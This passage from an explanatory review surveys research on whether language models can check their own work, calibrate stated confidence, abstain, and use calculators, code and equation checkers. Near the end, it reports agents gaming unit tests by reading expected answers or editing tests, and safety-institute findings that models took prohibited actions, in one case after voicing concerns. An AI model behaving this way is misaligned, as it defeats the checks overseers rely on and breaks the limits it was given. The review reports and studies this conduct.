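| Closing brackets in order | 17.1% | 15.2% | 38.1% | 88.7% |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 57.2% | 76.8% | 82.7% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 44.0% | 76.0% | 76.4% | 91.0% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3% | 82.9% | 83.8% | 92.0% |
| Sorting words | 35.0% | 2.8% | 50.8% | 64.3% |

The 2023 conclusion that language models can't find reasoning errors is out of date, at least for short puzzles. Of the two Qwen3 models, which are the same size, the one that generates reasoning before answering did much better on three tasks but hardly better on the other two. Even o3, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model, located the error in only about two-thirds of the word-sorting solutions.

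The researchers also tested whether models could recover from disruptions to their reasoning. They took correct chains of thought from nine open models, cut them off at five points, and inserted disruptions such as a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or a string of random characters. Each model then continued its own chain eight times. In most conditions, the model still reached the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations for almost every problem. Larger models recovered more often, and disruptions did more harm when they came early in the chain.

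Expressions of doubt seem to help with this recovery. When another model paraphrased a correct chain of reasoning, the reasoning model afterwards expressed less doubt and got fewer answers right, even though the paraphrase had added no error. Recovery also made the reasoning longer, more than tripling its length after some disruptions.

This is good evidence that reasoning models can recover from errors, but the errors were easier to catch than most real ones. All nine models had already solved every problem in the test, and another model had written the faulty steps. A model's own mistakes are harder to catch because it has just rated them as plausible. The models may also have solved the problem again from scratch without identifying the faulty step, much as the thinking models in Sinha and colleagues' addition task seemed to ignore their earlier answers.

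*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses in which most of the apparent checking in such models was "fake verification" that had little effect on the final answer.

### Training models to check their work

Developers can also reward checking directly. SCoRe, an influential early method by Kumar and colleagues, used reinforcement learning to train models to improve on their first attempt in a second one. Von Recum and colleagues report that it improved performance on reasoning tasks. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains a model to write three kinds of step: an ordinary step, a step that declares the previous one wrong, and a corrected replacement. Training begins with preferences for correct steps over incorrect ones, because a model that reasons badly would be learning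 both to judge and to repair steps from unreliable examples.

In *Learning to Self-Verify*, Chen and colleagues compared two ways of training the same models. One rewarded a model for solving mathematics problems, and the other rewarded it only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. Half of the solutions in each batch were wrong, so a model couldn't earn a high reward by approving everything. The table shows how often each model correctly judged solutions written by another model, and the average accuracy of its own answers across six tests.

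| Model | Verdicts right, before training | Verdicts right, trained to solve | Verdicts right, trained to check | Answers right, trained to solve | Answers right, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Training models to check answers greatly improved the smallest model's verdicts. Models trained this way also produced answers about as good as those of models trained to solve problems, and their reasoning was much shorter. The 7-billion-parameter model used about a quarter as many tokens. The researchers conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't make a model better at checking answers. That holds for the two smaller models, but the largest model's checking improved by 4.4 points when it was trained to solve, nearly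 as much as the 5.0 points it gained when trained to check.

A further test on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, helps separate the sources of improvement. The researchers had the smallest model write 32 answers to each problem and took a majority vote, then repeated the vote with the model's own verdicts included.

| Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH500 | Average single answer | Vote among 32 answers | Vote with its own verdicts |
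|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to solve | 53.7% | 54.2% | 53.0% |
| Trained to check | 54.6% | 55.2% | 56.4% |

For the model trained to check, the extra attempts added 0.6 percentage points and using the verdicts added another 1.2, or six more problems out of 500. For the model trained to solve, using the verdicts lowered the score. Better checking therefore had a small but measurable benefit. When the researchers alternated between the two kinds of training, the average accuracy of a single answer rose from 20.2% to 22.7% for the smallest model and from 38.9% to 40.3% for the largest. The researchers did not ask the models to revise, so these gains are in first answers.

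DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath-V2, from late 2025, applies a similar idea to full proofs, where checking the final answer isn't enough. The developers trained one model to grade proofs for rigour, then used its grades to reward a second model for writing sound proofs and for assessing its own work accurately. The self-assessment depends on the quality of the grader. If the grader misses an error, the second model can be rewarded both for the flawed proof and for judging it sound.

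### Whether checking is easier than producing

People who hope that models can correct themselves often assume that recognising a right answer is easier than finding one. Factorisation is the classic example. Finding two factors of 8,633 by trial division may require trying 24 prime numbers, ending with 89, while checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. The multiplication is also a different calculation from the search, which makes it partly independent, as a good check should be.

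In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested revision on SAT problems, in which the model has to choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula comes out true. Finding the values can be very hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. The researchers also used expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The rates below are calculated from their counts.

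| Model | SAT: wrong answers fixed | SAT: right answers lost | Humanity's Last Exam: wrong answers fixed | Humanity's Last Exam: right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 0.5% | 17% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 0.7% | 19% | 52% |

On SAT, the models fixed most of their errors and kept almost every right answer, which is what a working check should do. On the expert questions, they changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones. Their accuracy still rose, but only because they started with so few right answers. DeepSeek's, for example, went from 13.5% to 20.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model that started at 34%, changed 27% of its right answers to wrong ones and fixed 16% of its wrong ones, which raised its accuracy by about one percentage point.

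The researchers found the same pattern within BBEH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. Revision tended to help more on tasks that two language models had rated as easier to verify, with a rank correlation of 0.65. The researchers didn't compare revision with an equal number of independent attempts, so some of the gains may come from trying twice. On SAT, though, revision left nearly all the right answers unchanged, which would be very unlikely if the second attempt involved no checking.

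A long proof is a harder case. One bad step makes the proof fail, so the checker has to judge every step correctly, even if each is simple to follow and checking doesn't require the idea that made the proof possible. A checker that wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps will pass a correct 50-step proof only 36% of the time. If it becomes more lenient, it will miss more gaps. Tyen and colleagues saw a similar trade-off on much shorter solutions. When they had models examine every step separately and at length, the models wrongly reported errors in more of the sound solutions. A proof may also leave out a step, and then the checker has to supply the missing argument as well as check the steps that are there.

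Checking an obscure date can be as hard as recalling it. To check from memory whether a village postmaster was born on 3 May 1871, a model needs the same fact it needed to supply the date. It can rule out impossible answers, such as a birth after the person's death, and it may recognise a date that it failed to recall, which could account for the small real gain on trivia. If it never learned the date, more reasoning won't produce any evidence, and its verdict can be no better than chance, as in Kalai and colleagues' proof about unknown birthdays.

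## Training models to state their confidence and to abstain

A model that never learned the village postmaster's birthday can't check a date from memory, but it could still label the date as a guess. Training that rewards only right answers doesn't encourage this. Developers can instead reward a model for stating how likely its answer is to be right, or for abstaining when that chance is low.

### Rewards for honest probabilities

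A scoring rule turns a stated confidence and an outcome into a score. The rule is proper if forecasters get the best average score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

Some reasonable-looking scoring rules reward exaggerated confidence. Suppose a forecaster is 60% sure of an answer, and the penalty is the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average penalty is 0.48 for reporting 60% but only 0.40 for reporting 100%, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating. If the penalty is the square of the gap, the average is 0.24 for reporting 60% and 0.40 for reporting 100%. This squared penalty is the Brier score, which is proper, meaning that forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting their true confidence.

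Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract it from the usual reward for a right answer. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. With *c* equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the reward is

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − *q*)², and a wrong one loses *q*². If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

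$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2]-(1-p)\,q^2=2pq-q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The average reward is highest when the reported confidence *q* equals *p*, the probability that the answer is right. Any other report lowers it by the squared difference between *q* and *p*. If *p* is 60%, the model receives an average reward of 0.36 for reporting 60%, 0.27 for reporting 90% and 0.20 for reporting 100%. Reporting *p* gives an average reward of *p*², so the model still gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be right.

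The reward is also higher when a model's stated confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones, a property called discrimination. For example, suppose two calibrated models are each right 60% of the time. One states 60% on every question and gets an average reward of 0.36. The other states 90% on half the questions and 30% on the rest, and gets an average of (0.81 + 0.09)/2, or 0.45.

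There is a close link with the exams that Kalai and colleagues propose, in which each question states a confidence threshold *t*. Let a right answer earn 2(1 − *t*) and a wrong one lose 2*t*, which is the ratio they recommend, and let the model answer whenever *q* is at least *t*. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the two payments are

$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt=1-(1-q)^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad -\int_0^q 2t\,dt=-q^2$$

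These are exactly the payments in Damani and colleagues' reward, so training on it amounts to training for every threshold at once.

The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but it can't replace the Brier score here because its penalty has no upper limit. With this penalty, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0. The model would therefore score higher by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%.

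Damani and colleagues saw this happen in a toy task, where a model had to predict the next draw from five options after seeing at most five earlier draws. With the logarithmic score, the model almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, so its calibration was perfect even though its accuracy was zero. With the Brier score, it was right 34.4% of the time. On real questions, the model trained with the logarithmic score did not collapse, but it did slightly worse than the one trained with the Brier score.

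### Results of training on the confidence reward

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The model wrote its reasoning and answer, then analyzed what might be wrong, then stated its confidence. The researchers tested it on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

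| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Six other sets: accuracy | Six other sets: ECE | Six other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a second model trained to judge its answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
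| Rewarded for right answers and honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

These figures measure stated confidence, so the base model's poor score doesn't conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that base models are calibrated when confidence is measured by how often they repeat an answer.

When the model was rewarded only for right answers, its stated confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones at all. The average probability of its answer tokens did help separate them, with an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, slightly above the 0.69 of the model trained to state its confidence. On the six other datasets, the token probabilities scored only 0.60, against 0.68 for the model trained to state its confidence. Training on confidence seems to have made the model report information it mostly had already, in a form that carried over better to new tasks.

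The transfer is only partial. An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still large, and results vary considerably around that average. On CommonsenseQA, where every method got about 90% right, even the model rewarded only for right answers looked well calibrated, because it stated 85% to 100% confidence on almost every question. The researchers call this a spurious correlation. The model trained on confidence also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

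Most of the benefit came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Asking the model trained only on correctness to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA just from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the analysis, the ECE of the model trained on confidence rose from 0.03 to 0.09. The method also improved calibration in two other models, although Qwen3-8B's ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

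The best calibrated of the models trained on mathematics first imitated 500 examples of uncertainty analysis and then trained on the confidence reward. But its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%. It often found the right answer while reasoning, then put an apparently random number in the answer slot. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this on questions unrelated to mathematics raised its accuracy on those subjects to 49.8%.

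When the researchers sampled several answers from the trained model and weighted each vote by its stated confidence, the result beat a plain majority vote on average across seven datasets. Althoubi had found no reliable gain from confidence weighting in models without this training.

A simpler method rewards abstention, giving 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. A model scores best if it answers only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. Damani and colleagues found that this method improved calibration much less, with an ECE of 0.31 on HotpotQA. They point out that it teaches the model only whether an answer's chance of being right is above or below 50%, and that a model which learns to abstain on hard questions may stop trying to solve them. However, they tested the method by forbidding the model to abstain and asking for its confidence, a skill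 it had not practised. *UCPO* (2026) tries to fix such schemes by adjusting the reward for uncertainty as the model improves and according to how hard each question is.

### How right-or-wrong rewards inflate confidence

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and each answer is right that often on questions like this. If the model samples its answers in those proportions, it is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, of the time. If it always answers A, it is right 60% of the time. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%. This makes the model more accurate, but its probability for A no longer matches the 60% chance that A is right.

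Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, measured this in Qwen3-8B. As they trained it on mathematics with a right-or-wrong reward, its average confidence, taken from the probabilities of its responses, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Across five benchmarks, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, while a measure of overconfidence, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. (By the printed definition this measure can't exceed the ECE, but the trained model's ECE was 0.248, so the researchers presumably averaged over the overconfident bins alone.)

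The size and direction of the effect depend on the measure. The ECE of the response probabilities fell from 0.311 to 0.248 because the model got more answers right. The model's overconfidence when it stated its confidence in words also fell, from 0.426 to 0.363. But the AUROC of stated confidence dropped from 0.609 to 0.532, close to chance.

Ma and colleagues also suggest why adding a confidence penalty to the same reward might hurt accuracy. If a model is overconfident, and its more confident responses are more often right, then a training step that makes right responses more probable also raises its average confidence. Better calibration requires lowering that average, so the two goals push the parameters in opposite directions. This is compatible with the proof by Damani and colleagues that the best possible model is both accurate and calibrated, because they don't prove that training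 will reach that model.

The proposed remedy separates the two signals. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then its confidence. The correctness reward adjusts only the probabilities of the reasoning and answer tokens, and the confidence reward adjusts only those of the confidence tokens. The target for the confidence combines whether this answer was right with how many of the model's eight attempts at the same problem were right.

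| Qwen3-8B, average of five mathematics benchmarks | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| Damani and colleagues' combined reward | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| Separate rewards | 60.8% | 0.128 |

The combined reward lowered accuracy by less than one point in this comparison. The drop is nearly four points if the baseline is the 60.4% that the right-or-wrong model reached without having to state a confidence. The drop was larger on the difficult AIME 2024 competition, at 32.8% against 40.0%, although that is a gap of about two problems out of 30. Damani and colleagues had found almost no drop in their own mathematics experiment, so the conflict probably depends on the model and the difficulty of the problems.

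Ma and colleagues' theorem about the best confidence assumes a proper scoring rule, but their confidence reward uses the absolute difference between confidence and target, the kind of penalty that made the forecaster above exaggerate. Including the success rate of all eight attempts in the target should reduce this problem. The measured calibration is good, but that result doesn't follow from the theorem.

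### Measuring how often models guess

Testing whether commercial models abstain when they should requires questions that many of them can't answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,000 such questions from the testing company Artificial Analysis, covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no search tool, and the prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model marks each response as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted.

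The benchmark reports accuracy over all questions, and also a "hallucination rate":

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{not attempted}}$$

This formula excludes right answers, so the rate is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly. A third figure, the net score, is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong answers per 100 questions, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1.

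The table shows results for 100 questions, calculated from percentages published in November 2025. The accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro, released that month, comes from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and the rate comes from *Google’s Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Right answers as a share of right and wrong |
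|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53 | 41 | 6 | 88% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | 42% |

Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate of the four models but also had the highest rate, because when it didn't give the right answer, it nearly always gave a wrong one rather than abstaining. Claude 4.5 Haiku had by far the lowest rate, but its definite answers were less likely to be right than Gemini 3 Pro's. The last column shows how far a user can trust a definite answer, and calculating it requires both the rate and the accuracy.

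A year later, the models differed even more. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports a rate of 15% for that model at the end of September, compared with 51% for GPT-6 Astra. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or belonged to the public sample, added new ones, and corrected ambiguous or wrong ones. On the revised set, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The company measured 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 in late October and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

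The questions changed, so the drop from 15% to 4% doesn't show that Argon improved. One possible cause of the drop is the correction of faulty questions. When a model rarely answers wrongly, mistakes in the answer key can account for a good part of its recorded errors.

The rate of guessing among Google's leading models still fell sharply, from 88% to 15% before the revision, which shows that a high rate isn't a fixed property of large language models. Anthropic's rate hardly changed. Claude 4.1 Opus, the best model in the 2025 paper, had an accuracy of 36% and a net score of 4.8, which imply a rate of about 49%. Claude Opus 5.5 has a rate of 50% on the newer questions.

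Claude Fable 5.2 is currently the most accurate model, with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67. It must therefore get about 12 questions in 100 wrong and abstain or answer partly on about 9. Its rate is about 57%, more than ten times Argon's, but this is a share of only the 21 questions in 100 that it didn't get right. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the list, at 8%. A model that refused every question would have the best possible rate, 0%.

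### Whether abstaining costs right answers

Artificial Analysis' September comparison gave both models the same questions, so it allows a rough answer. Out of 100, Gemini 4 Argon got 50 right and about 8 wrong, while GPT-6 Astra got 63 right and about 19 wrong. Their net scores were almost equal, at 42 and 43.

Which model is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. With no penalty, Astra is ahead by 13 points. If each wrong answer cancels three right ones, as it would for someone who wants to be 75% sure of an answer, Argon scores about 27 and Astra about 6.

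Some of those 13 points may be questions that Argon would have got right if it had answered. Its accuracy was five points lower than its predecessor's, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, although it was far ahead on the company's index of general ability. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Kalai and colleagues' test of GPT-5-mini is cleaner because it used a single model, which withheld about ten wrong answers for every right one.

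Any confidence signal with an AUROC below 1 ranks some right answers below some wrong ones, so no threshold can remove every error and keep every right answer. A stricter threshold can lower the hallucination rate by discarding more right answers along with the errors, but a better signal can lower it without that added loss. To show which change occurred, testers would have to publish how many right answers a model loses as it abstains more often.

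### Rates with the same name

Developers publish their own hallucination rates. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, published in the magazine Fortune, Forlini (2026) tracked the rate given in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra. It was 4.2% in the first version, 2% a few hours later, and 4.2% again by the next day. The rate for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, test setup and run. That much variation is enough to halve a rate of 4.2%.

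The same model had a rate of 51% on AA-Omniscience, more than ten times higher. Both figures could be correct. Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions, gets 950 right, gets 42 wrong and declines to answer 8. It is wrong on 4.2% of the questions. Artificial Analysis divides the wrong answers by all the questions the model didn't get right, so its rate is 42 out of 50, or 84%.

OpenAI's figure may differ for other reasons, such as easier questions, but outsiders can't tell. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Forlini that the model's technical document gave "barely any details" about this test and omitted even the number of questions. Readers can't compare developers' rates without the questions, the formula and the rules about tools and abstention.

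### Why measuring calibration requires an answer key

A model trained to state its confidence may still be miscalibrated on new kinds of questions. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves that, in general, measuring calibration error requires answers already marked right or wrong (labels).

The proof compares two cases in which the questions, the answers and everything the model writes about them are the same, and only the answer key differs. In both, the model answers 1,000 questions and states 80% confidence each time. If 800 answers are right under the first key, the calibration error is zero. If only 300 are right under the second, the error is 0.5. An estimate of the error made without the key must be the same in both cases, so it is off by at least 0.25 in one of them. Adding more questions or having the model examine its answers further doesn't lower this minimum.

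If the true error could be anything from 0 to δ, every estimate made without labels is off by at least δ/2 in the worst case. Wang gives this worst case as one half, but it gets that high only in extreme situations, such as when a model is always 100% confident and might be right about everything or nothing.

The result depends on assuming that nothing is known about how the model's confidence relates to its accuracy, except that the relation changes smoothly with confidence. Past tests of the same model on similar questions would narrow the possibilities, and so would checking its answers for logical consistency. If a model gives two different birthdays for the same person with 90% confidence in each, it is overconfident whatever the true date, because at most one can be right. The tuned models in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' experiment showed the same kind of inconsistency when their confidence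 in four competing options added up to far more than 100%. However, a model whose answers never contradict each other could still be consistently wrong.

The theorem also doesn't imply that confidence is useless for spotting errors. In Wang's tests of three models on MMLU, confidence correlated with accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.95. Confidence can be badly calibrated and still separate right answers from wrong ones well. Wang also reports that confidence did not predict the size of the calibration error, but the evidence for this is weaker. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.53, and the argument relies on two of the three not being statistically significant.

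Even with labels, calibration is harder to measure than accuracy. For a model with error rate ε and *m* labelled answers, Wang shows that the uncertainty in the calibration error is roughly

$$\left(\frac{L\varepsilon}{m}\right)^{1/3}$$

where *L* limits how sharply the gap between confidence and accuracy can change from one confidence level to the next. The theorem leaves a constant factor open, so this is an order of magnitude. Taking *L* as 1, Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA test, with 1,000 questions and an error rate of 38%, has an uncertainty of about 0.07. The fall in ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 is far larger than that. The difference between 0.03 and the 0.07 of the separate judging model is not, and could be noise.

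More accurate models need more labelled answers to test their calibration. Measuring calibration error to within the model's own error rate, ε, requires about 1/ε² labelled answers, which is 100 for a model that errs 10% of the time and 10,000 for one that errs 1% of the time. Testers can reduce this number by choosing which confidence levels to sample from.

### What calibrated confidence is worth to a user

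Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 questions, 60 of them with 90% confidence and 40 with 25%. It will make 6 errors in the high-confidence group and 30 in the low-confidence group. A user with time to check 40 answers would find about 14 errors by choosing at random, and 30 by checking the 40 low-confidence answers. The other 6 errors would remain, and nothing in the model's output distinguishes them from the 54 correct answers given with the same confidence.

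The user now knows where to look for the 30 errors but still doesn't have the right answers, and confidence training doesn't provide them. On HotpotQA, the model that Damani and colleagues rewarded for accurate confidence estimates as well as right answers was no more accurate than the one they rewarded for right answers alone. If a model gives a date for the postmaster's birthday and correctly reports a 0.3% chance that it is right, the user still doesn't know the actual date.

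## Calculators, code and proof checkers as outside checks

For some questions, an ordinary program can both show that an answer is wrong and supply the right one, while a confidence score can only indicate that the answer may be wrong. Many chatbots can now call a calculator or run code while they write, and the program's result doesn't depend on the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. But the model still has to set up the calculation and interpret the result.

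### One word problem through a calculator

Suppose a school orders 37 boxes of 144 pencils and sends back 5 damaged boxes. The right expression for the number of pencils it keeps is (37 − 5) × 144, which equals 4,608.

| Step | Done by | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide to use the calculator | Model | It does the sum itself and gets it wrong |
| Turn the question into an expression | Model | It writes 37 × 144 − 5 |
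| Evaluate the expression | Program | Almost nothing |
| Report the result | Model | It copies 4,608 as 4,068, or ignores it |

The calculator guarantees only the third step. If the model mistakenly writes 37 × 144 − 5, the program evaluates that expression correctly and returns 5,323, but the result doesn't answer the original question.

In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and six open models the same questions under three conditions: with no tool, with a tool they had to use, and with a tool they could choose to use. When use was optional, Gemma 3 27B used the calculator for all 1,000 multiplications and got almost all of them right. On GSM-Hard, a set of school word problems with large numbers, it used the calculator 94% of the time but got only 56% of the answers right. Most of the errors presumably came from the steps the model did itself, although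 a limit of 512 tokens per reply may have cut some solutions short.

Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, did worse with a calculator than without one. Requiring it to use the calculator corrected 10 of its wrong answers on GSM-Hard but made 219 of its right answers wrong. On the multiplication problems, the requirement corrected no answers and made 166 right ones wrong, so this model evidently couldn't write a proper calculator call or use the result.

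Whether a tool call is required can also affect a model's accuracy. *Where Should the Code Go?* (2026) tested models on a simulated inventory. Asking GPT-5.4 mini for more reasoning lowered its accuracy from 76.0% to 34.9% when the software forced it to answer through a tool call, but raised its accuracy from 86.5% to 93.2% when it could choose whether to make a call.

### Whether models call the calculator when they need it

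A one-line program would have counted the Ds in DEEPSEEK correctly, but only if the model ran it. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) points out that a model may do a small multiplication itself instead of calling a tool, and get it wrong. In long tasks it may also skip calls to save space.

Other models call tools routinely. On a set of mathematics problems chosen to encourage the use of code, *From Proof to Program* (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 ran code on 99.8% of problems and GPT-5 on 73.7%. A high rate doesn't show that a model can detect when it needs help, and frequent tool use can do harm on problems that call for a proof. The paper found that code output replaced mathematical argument in 54.3% of the solutions it classed as high-risk. The formula *n*² + *n* + 41 shows the danger. It gives a prime number for every *n* from 0 to 39, so a program that tests only those forty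 cases finds no exception, but at *n* = 40 the result is 41 × 41.

Wu and colleagues tested whether models call tools when they need them. Mistral Small 3.1 had to square numbers of up to 40 digits, and a calculator would have corrected its answer on 656 of 1,000 questions. It called the calculator on 351 of those 656 (54%) and on 204 of the other 344 (59%), so its choices were about as good as random ones. (Another passage in the paper seems to put the number of corrected answers at one, but the model's score of 35% when it decided for itself whether to call fits 656.) GPT-5.5 rarely reported needing help on GSM-Hard, missed many calls that would have helped, and made some calls after reporting no need.

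The models' activations were a better guide to when they needed the calculator than their own decisions to call it. The researchers trained a probe on each open model's activations to predict, before any call, whether the model's unaided answer would be wrong. They then used its predictions to decide when to call the calculator.

| Model | GSM-Hard accuracy, model decides | Problems with a call | GSM-Hard accuracy, probe decides | Problems with a call |
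|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65% | 31% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61% | 63% | 62% | 34% |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 59% | 56% | 60% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 94% | 59% | 29% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 51% | 5% | 43% | 43% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2% | 97% | 10% | 86% |

Five of the six models did slightly better with fewer calls. Mistral lost eight points because the probe predicts whether a model needs help, and a model that uses the calculator badly can need help without benefiting from a call. The researchers also trained probes to predict the benefit of a call directly, but these worked much less well because the benefit depends on what the tool returns and how the model uses it.

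Calculators are fast and free, so if a model uses them well, its developer can require it to use one for all arithmetic. Deciding whether to call a tool matters more when the tool costs money or returns unreliable results.

### Unit tests and how models exploit them

Programmers check code with unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the correct ones. Suppose a model writes a function to identify leap years, and the tests cover 2023, 2024 and 2025. A function that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4 passes all three tests, but it wrongly identifies 1900 as a leap year.

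Running more tests improves the chance of catching a fault, but slowly. If a fault affects 1% of inputs, there is an 82% chance that 20 tests on randomly chosen inputs will all pass, and it takes about 300 tests to lower that chance to 5%. A test can also check too little of the output. In the inventory simulation, GPT-5.4 mini gave the wrong starting stock in 208 cases. In 166 of those cases it still correctly predicted whether the stock would run out, so a test of that prediction alone would have missed 80% of the errors.

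These gaps become more serious when a model is rewarded for passing the tests. A function that returns "yes" for 2024 and "no" for every other year also passes the three tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards would give it the same reward as a correct function, so a model that happens to produce such a function can learn to produce more like it. An agent with access to the files may also read the expected answers or change the tests.

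Agents do find such routes. NIST, the US standards agency, examined records of agents working on coding and other tasks, and reported only the cases of cheating that its reviewers confirmed. In one type, which NIST calls solution contamination, an agent solves a task using information it wouldn't have in the real situation that the test imitates.

The UK government's AI Security Institute measured how often language models cheated on cybersecurity tasks without being prompted to. It counted any action that went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. A language model read the records and flagged violations, and the institute treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* adds that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes recognised the problem with a prohibited action and raised concerns, but carried it out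 anyway.

### Checking equations as the model writes them

*Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes a program that checks a model's mathematics while the model is still reasoning, whereas a unit test usually examines finished code. The program scans the text for completed equations, such as (*x* + 1)² = *x*² + 1, and a computer algebra system substitutes numbers for the symbols. At *x* = 2 the left side is 9 and the right side is 5, so the equation fails. The program then deletes whatever the model wrote after the faulty line and adds a short note that the line is wrong, with the two values that disagree. The model has to correct the line itself. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds, and the program intervenes at most three times per question.

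The researchers tested three open models on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, five times each.

| Model | Right without checks | Right with checks | Answers interrupted | Gain among flagged answers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% | 10.2 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% | 6.0 |

Accuracy hardly changed on answers that the checker didn't flag, so the gains came from the interventions. Replies were only 6% to 7% longer. Qwen3-30B gained most on problems it solved in only some attempts, where failures were more likely to come from a slip than from not knowing the method.

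Depending on the model, 22% to 72% of the wrong answers written without checks contained an equation that failed. With the checks on, 21% to 51% of these answers came out right, but some would have done so on any second attempt. The net fall in wrong answers, which ranged from 1.8% to 14.9%, is a fairer measure.

The checker also interrupts some work that would have led to a right answer. More than half of Qwen3-30B's unchecked answers contained an equation that failed the check, but only 37.6% were wrong, so at least 15 answers in 100 were right despite a failed equation. In some of these, the model may have recovered from the error or never used the faulty line. In others, the checker may have been mistaken, because it tests each equation without its context. For example, √(*x*²) = *x* fails for negative numbers but holds in a problem about lengths.

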